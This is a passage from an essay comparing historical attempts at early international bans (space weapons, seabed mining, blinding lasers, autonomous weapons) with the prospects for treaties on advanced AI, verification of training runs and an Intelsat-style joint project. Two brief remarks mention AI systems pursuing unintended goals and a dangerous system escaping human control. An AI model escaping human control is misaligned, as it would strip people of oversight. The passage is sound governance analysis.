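The history so far contains nine attempts at an early rule, counting the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and the ban on claiming territory in space separately. The table compares them on seven conditions that could explain why some worked. The last three rows record the outcomes separately, because negotiators can adopt a text that the leading states never join, and states can join a treaty and then break it.

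| | Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1963–67 | Territorial claims in space, 1961–67 | Weather warfare, 1974–77 | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Moon minerals, 1979 | Seabed minerals, 1982 | New weapons of mass destruction, since 1975 | Radiological weapons, 1979–92 | Autonomous weapons, 2013–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few leading states | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Partly | No |
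| They agreed beforehand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| They gave up little | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Definable object | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Breaches visible or tolerable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Unclear who would gain | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
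| Earlier non-binding text | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Binding text adopted** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Leading states joined** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Most, after 1994 | – | – | – |
| **Rule kept** | No proven breach | Yes | No known breach | No known breach | Untested | Untested | – | – | – |

These entries are judgements about what governments believed at the time, and some were hard to decide. The row on breaches is the least reliable, because its entries may reflect the outcome they are supposed to explain. Governments that want a ban tend to decide they can do without inspections, as Kennedy's did in 1962, while those that don't want one tend to stress how easily others could cheat.

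### Conditions that vary together

The table leaves out consensus because all nine attempts went through bodies that worked by consensus, although the seabed conference eventually voted. Since successes and failures share this feature, it cannot by itself explain the stalemate over autonomous weapons. It does affect whether a state that objects can block a treaty or only refuse to join it. Under the consensus rule, Russia and the United States could stop the parties in Geneva from starting treaty negotiations in 2026. When the seabed conference voted in 1982, the United States could not block the convention, so it stayed out.

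In each of the four successes, the leading states had agreed on at least part of the rule beforehand, gave up little, had a workable definition and could tolerate the violations they might fail to detect. These conditions probably depend on one another, because a government with little to lose can agree on a text with its rival faster, argues less about definitions and worries less about cheating. The table cannot show whether having little to lose produced the other conditions or just accompanied them, because seven yes-or-no conditions allow 128 combinations and nine cases can cover at most nine. Two of the four successes also come from the same treaty.

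The Moon Agreement failed even though there were few leading states, and the laser ban succeeded even though several countries could build the weapon. An earlier non-binding text preceded the space treaty, but one also preceded the 1982 seabed rules, and states agreed to the bans on lasers and weather warfare without one. States were most uncertain about who would gain from lunar territory and from weapons nobody had invented, and they reached agreement only on the territory.

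Negotiations can also stall even when the major powers would give up little by agreeing. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had much use for radiological weapons, and they presented a joint draft ban, but other governments held it up in pursuit of different aims.

### Comparisons that hold more constant

Comparing two parts of one negotiation, or two negotiations between the same states, is more informative because fewer things differ. In 1966 the same 28 governments quickly accepted the ban on territorial claims, which required none of them to give anything up, but argued for months about tracking stations, where the United States had existing agreements to protect. Similarly, most industrial countries stayed out of the seabed rules in 1982 and joined after 1994, once governments had removed the duties to hand over technology and pay for the Enterprise.

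Space later became harder to regulate. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. They were still the two leading states, and both had reason to fear an arms race in orbit, but by then their armed forces relied heavily on satellites. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it, and Soviet negotiators asked for the American Space Shuttle to count as a weapon.

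The cases in each comparison also differed in other ways. Resolutions had already covered territorial claims but not tracking stations. By 1994 the Cold War was over, and few people still expected anyone to make a fortune from the seabed soon. Satellites had become harder to check as well as more valuable. Still, all three comparisons suggest that how much the leading states would have to give up matters most.

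The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reached a similar conclusion about two environmental treaties in an article excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. The Montreal Protocol largely ended production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, while the Kyoto Protocol did little to reduce greenhouse gases. He estimated that the United States would have gained from obeying the Montreal Protocol even if no other country had, but would have lost from obeying the Kyoto Protocol even if every other party had.

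### How the choice of cases could mislead

All nine attempts reached a UN body and left records, so the sample excludes ideas the leading states would not discuss, such as President Tubman's proposal to slow space exploration. Governments may also propose early bans mainly on weapons whose value they already doubt, which would make early bans look easier to negotiate than they are.

The table also omits weapons that armies had already used, so it leaves out the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union secretly violated that treaty until defectors exposed its programme (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Including the treaty would put a broken rule in the last row. "No known breach" is weak evidence that a rule works if nobody wanted to do what it bans.

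Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* covers more bans than the table, including some on weapons in regular use. Scharre finds that bans work best when few countries have to take part, the line between what is allowed and what is banned is simple, and the weapon has little military value. This broadly agrees with the table, but the two rest partly on the same evidence because Scharre counts the bans on weather warfare and blinding lasers as successes.

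### Two leading states and private developers

Two countries lead in advanced AI, as they did in space in 1966. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the companies building the most capable systems. Scharre notes that arms control was easier in the Cold War because there were only two great powers.

When the US and Soviet governments negotiated rules for space in 1966, they owned the rockets. Most advanced AI, by contrast, comes from companies. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, writes in his review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University counted for 2022. In 2021 the US government set aside $1.5 billion for academic AI research outside defence, about as much as Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory alone.

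Private ownership need not prevent a treaty. The Outer Space Treaty requires governments to supervise their companies, and chemical manufacturers accept international inspectors. China showed how far a government can go when it broke up some of its technology companies between 2020 and 2023, at a cost of trillions of dollars in share value. Chesterman doubts that the United States or the European Union would bear such a cost. In his view, users want limits but lack the leverage that companies have, and companies have no interest in limits that reduce their profits.

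OpenAI's leaders themselves proposed limits on AI in November 2026, but companies that favour limits in general may still fight a particular treaty. A society of space enthusiasts with one hired lobbyist helped keep the United States out of the Moon Agreement, and AI companies have far more money and better access to politicians.

### What the leading states would give up

AI fails this condition more clearly than any other. Governments expect AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, and they already use it for both. The historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe add that expanding a nuclear arsenal brings little strategic value once a state can retaliate after any attack, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having.

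A treaty limited to superintelligence might be different. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but argues that states would benefit so much from controlling superintelligence that they would probably tolerate a fairly high risk of exposing some secrets to inspectors. If both governments believed that nobody could control such a system, they would give up no more by renouncing it than they did by renouncing bombs in orbit. But if either thought it could control the system, the ban would require it to give up the most valuable technology it had ever expected to own.

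How much a government would lose by accepting a ban on superintelligence depends on beliefs that governments do not yet share. In 1963, American officials could compare an orbital bomb with the missiles they already had, but nobody can make a similar comparison for superintelligence. Companies that expect to control it also have a strong incentive to tell their governments that they can.

A smaller agreement might be easier to reach. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, a Canadian professor who studies AI and strategy, imagines one under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance but could still carry them out. Daley thinks this would appeal to both governments if neither expected a short lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a lead could be decisive, the country in front would lose by warning its rival. The 70% favourite refused a deal for the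 same reason in the earlier example of two states racing for territory.

### Drawing a line through general-purpose systems

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) concludes that broad bans on AI are unlikely to succeed because the technology has so many uses. A treaty would have to be limited to some part of the technology.

Scharre applies a test from the strategist Thomas Schelling, who thought that the most powerful limits are simple and rest on differences of kind rather than degree. "No gas" worked between European armies in the Second World War, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. "No nuclear weapons in orbit" passes this test, but a limit on training computation fails it because nothing changes in a model at exactly 10²⁴ operations.

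Numerical limits can still hold. The START treaties capped American and Russian nuclear warheads and the missiles and bombers that carry them. When Russia suspended its participation in the last of them in 2023, both countries said they would keep to the caps, according to Wasil and colleagues. But warheads can be counted, and they don't become more powerful when someone publishes a better algorithm, as AI can.

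In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), warns against assuming that nuclear technology came with a clearer line between peaceful and military use than AI does. She finds that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centered on disagreements about where peaceful use ended. Governments drew that line through years of bargaining. By her account, the lack of an obvious boundary in AI is a difficulty but not a reason to give up.

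Negotiators could try to define the forbidden system by its purpose, as they did with lasers "specifically designed" to blind. Scharre finds that successful early bans usually work this way. This approach would help with an AI system built to design biological weapons, but not much with superintelligence, because a company could build a dangerous system for a harmless purpose.

### Visible data centres and copyable software

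A foreign government can notice the data centres used for large training runs, but learning more through inspections is harder. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because access that reveals cheating also reveals secrets a rival could use in a war. Daley applies this argument to AI. The same building may train a commercial model, analyse intelligence and support the armed forces, so inspectors checking one training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computers and where its bottlenecks are.

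Daley compares this with the failure to ban all nuclear tests in 1963. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept, not on a seismologist's figure. In the end the two sides left underground tests out of the treaty.

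Daley expects doubts about compliance with an AI agreement to reinforce themselves. A state that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves its rival less sure that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement then cite that uncertainty to demand closer inspection, and the fear of spying grows. Better analytical tools may make this worse, because a rival can use them to extract more secrets from the same records. Daley proposes monitoring that discloses only whether a state has complied. Researchers have measured and reduced unwanted disclosure in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that such monitoring would withstand a hostile government.

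Mauricio Baker is more hopeful, arguing in a study of nuclear inspections that states could make AI as verifiable as nuclear weapons if they concentrated on chips and developed the verification methods in advance. Sophia Hatz (2025) cites the study in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works.

Copying is harder to deal with. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who obtains the file can run the model on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it. Hatz notes that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel. A single hidden copy of a dangerous model could matter a great deal, unlike a single hidden bomb in orbit in the 1960s. Inspectors would therefore have to detect a forbidden training run before it ended.

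### Rapid progress and slow diplomacy

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have lasted thirteen years, and AI has changed greatly in that time. Other UN agreements came much faster. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the 1963 resolution in about four weeks, and the space committee wrote the Outer Space Treaty in five months. In both cases the leading states wanted an agreement before the formal talks began. Delay seems to result mainly from disagreement, although a government that wants delay can easily cause it when decisions require consensus.

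Scientists spent two decades developing the monitoring methods for the 1996 nuclear test ban. Daley wants a similar group for AI to work in short cycles, because a limit can become obsolete while experts are still testing how to check it. For example, some models can gain new abilities by reasoning for longer during use, without any new training run for inspectors to see.

An AI treaty would also have to last. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first START treaty, signed in 1991, perhaps the closest precedent because of its detailed technical requirements and methods of checking compliance. It ran for 15 years, until long after the Soviet Union collapsed. The last treaty in the series expired in February 2026 (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026). Nuclear missiles change slowly enough for a 15-year term, but an AI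 treaty of that length would need its technical limits revised many times.

Governments have some non-binding texts on AI to build on. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, more than 20 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged risks from the misuse of advanced AI and from systems that pursue unintended goals. But the declaration doesn't prohibit anything, whereas the 1963 resolution on orbital weapons already contained the rule that later became law, including most of its wording.

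### Harding's case for the space treaty

Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind now at Cambridge University, thinks the Outer Space Treaty shows that such obstacles can be overcome. In *Lessons from history* (Harding, 2020), she pointed out that rivals agreed on it in the middle of the Cold War, when the world was at least as dangerous as it is today. She considers the treaty's brevity a strength because the negotiators settled a few principles without waiting until they could predict everything. She gives most of the credit to political leadership.

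Harding developed the comparison in her 2024 book *AI Needs You*, which also discusses the treaty alongside the problem of autonomous weapons, according to a review in the Morning Star. She prefers her comparison to the one with nuclear weapons. In the BCG Henderson Institute interview *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, she argues that calling AI an arms race helps turn it into one, because anything seems permissible in a race.

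In 2020 she conceded that the treaty could not deal with space debris or military rivalry, and that its drafters had not expected private companies to reach space. The last point is overstated, since the treaty's rule on supervising companies came out of a dispute about whether to allow them in space at all.

Chesterman agrees with Harding that governments should not leave AI to the people who build it, but he calls the space race a curious example because a single businessman, Elon Musk, now dominates the American space programme and is also a leading figure in AI. He considers it an exaggeration to describe AI as "a blank sheet for global norms", as Harding's book does, partly because space was never a blank sheet either. He also notes that much of her story depends on three American presidents, and sees little hope of similar leadership in Donald Trump's second term.

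The record partly supports Harding's argument about leadership. Kennedy accepted a ban without inspectors over the objections of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a more cautious president might not have. But most of his civilian advisers did not want the weapon he was giving up. A president who limited American AI would have to overrule the country's richest companies as well as its generals. Harding's other argument holds up better. Negotiators can agree on a few principles while most of the details are still unknown, as long as the principles do not take away something a leading state values.

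### The nuclear comparison

Proposals for AI treaties more often borrow from nuclear history, which includes a much bolder early attempt than the space treaty. In 1946 an American report proposed a UN authority that would own every uranium mine and every plant making material for bombs. The United States presented a version of this to the UN as the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. One work Hatz reviews concludes from this that rivals will not accept a proposal that locks in one country's lead. A country that was behind in AI might see a halt to development the same way.

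Countries agreed on binding limits for nuclear weapons only after the weapons had spread. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. By then, five states had tested one. If AI follows this pattern, a treaty would come after several countries had built dangerous systems. That would be too late if the first such system escaped human control.

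Enthusiasts had tried to put aviation under international control even earlier. Chesterman recounts that in the 1930s and 1940s, supporters of an international air force hoped it would keep the peace. The UN Charter included a weaker version, under which states would make forces available to the Security Council by special agreement, but no state has concluded such an agreement.

Chesterman also lists ways nuclear technology was easier to control than AI. It uses specific materials that only some countries have, and bombs are expensive to build and difficult to hide. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had also shown everyone what the weapon did, while AI has produced no comparable disaster. Röhrlich considers the usual account of Hiroshima's effect too simple, because governments still took more than a decade to create the IAEA. Eisenhower, who proposed the agency in 1953, also wanted to promote nuclear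 technology and secure American leadership in it. Röhrlich writes that states adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not the most reliable ones available.

Hatz defends the comparison despite such differences, arguing that it helps researchers see what will not work. On that view, the failed Baruch Plan is more useful to AI negotiators than the IAEA.

### Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes a less familiar precedent, Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite system. The report considers how a group of countries might jointly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that performs as well as the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant mental work.

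Congress committed the United States to an international satellite system in August 1962. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so at least one European member had to agree. If the members were deadlocked after 60 days, another 8.5% was enough for some of these decisions.

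The American government kept the negotiations out of the UN because it feared that the Soviet Union would delay them and that developing countries would insist on one vote per state. It promised to renegotiate later in return for favourable terms at the start, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped its share of the votes at 40%. By then the system had covered the whole world for four years.

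The interim agreements are the most useful precedent for anyone drafting early rules. They set terms quickly but committed every member to reconsider them, which partly answers Collingridge's worry that early decisions are hard to reverse. The Moon Agreement's review clause achieved nothing, but Intelsat's members had a stronger reason to renegotiate because they were running a valuable service together and had to settle who would control it.

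Intelsat is much less helpful as a model for restraint. Its members joined to receive something, and none had to stop building anything dangerous. The Soviet Union stayed outside and set up a small rival system, which did little harm to anyone. China would be outside an AI project of American allies and would have strong reasons to compete with it. Forethought acknowledges that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war, but considers a small group of allies much more feasible. Forethought also estimates the AI market at more than $600 billion, compared with $23 billion for satellite communications, which gives allies more to share and the United States more to lose by sharing it.

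### A declaration, a ban or a regulator

On this evidence, a statement of principles is the most likely early agreement on advanced AI. It would commit governments to general aims, such as keeping humans in control, without limiting any particular system. States have produced such texts, including the 2019 principles on autonomous weapons, even when they agreed on little else. The American votes against UN work on AI in 2026 suggest that the United States and China would have to settle the wording first and the General Assembly would endorse it afterwards, as it did in October 1963. The same two governments would also determine whether the principles became law. The 1963 space principles were written into a treaty just over three years later, while the 2019 principles have led only to more talks.

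A ban on one specific act is less likely but plausible, provided that neither leading state wants to commit the act. The best candidate is a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, which the American and Chinese presidents both spoke against in 2024. Neither government could check the other's command system, but each has its own reasons to keep a human in charge. Each would therefore benefit from obeying the ban even if the other cheated, as the United States would have under the Montreal Protocol. This also makes the ban weak, because it would mostly forbid what both states already intend to avoid.

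A ban on superintelligence looks equally narrow on paper, but to enforce it governments would have to track chips, monitor data centres and restrict research, as the draft by Scher and colleagues shows. It would need most of the machinery of a full regulatory system, in which an international body continuously inspects or licenses developers.

That kind of system is the least likely to come early. The IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima, and states agreed on chemical weapons inspections nearly eight decades after the first large gas attacks of the First World War. The International Seabed Authority is the only full regulator in the table that governments designed in advance, but the leading states refused its original terms. In 2026 it still had no rules for commercial mining.

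A disaster could change what governments will accept. Zaidi and Dafoe find that radical proposals won serious support after 1945 because the bomb was so shocking and the war had discredited ordinary politics. That support faded within a few years, before the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on anything. A shock caused by AI might leave just as little time. That is a good reason to follow Daley's advice and have experts from rival countries test monitoring methods together before treaty negotiations begin.
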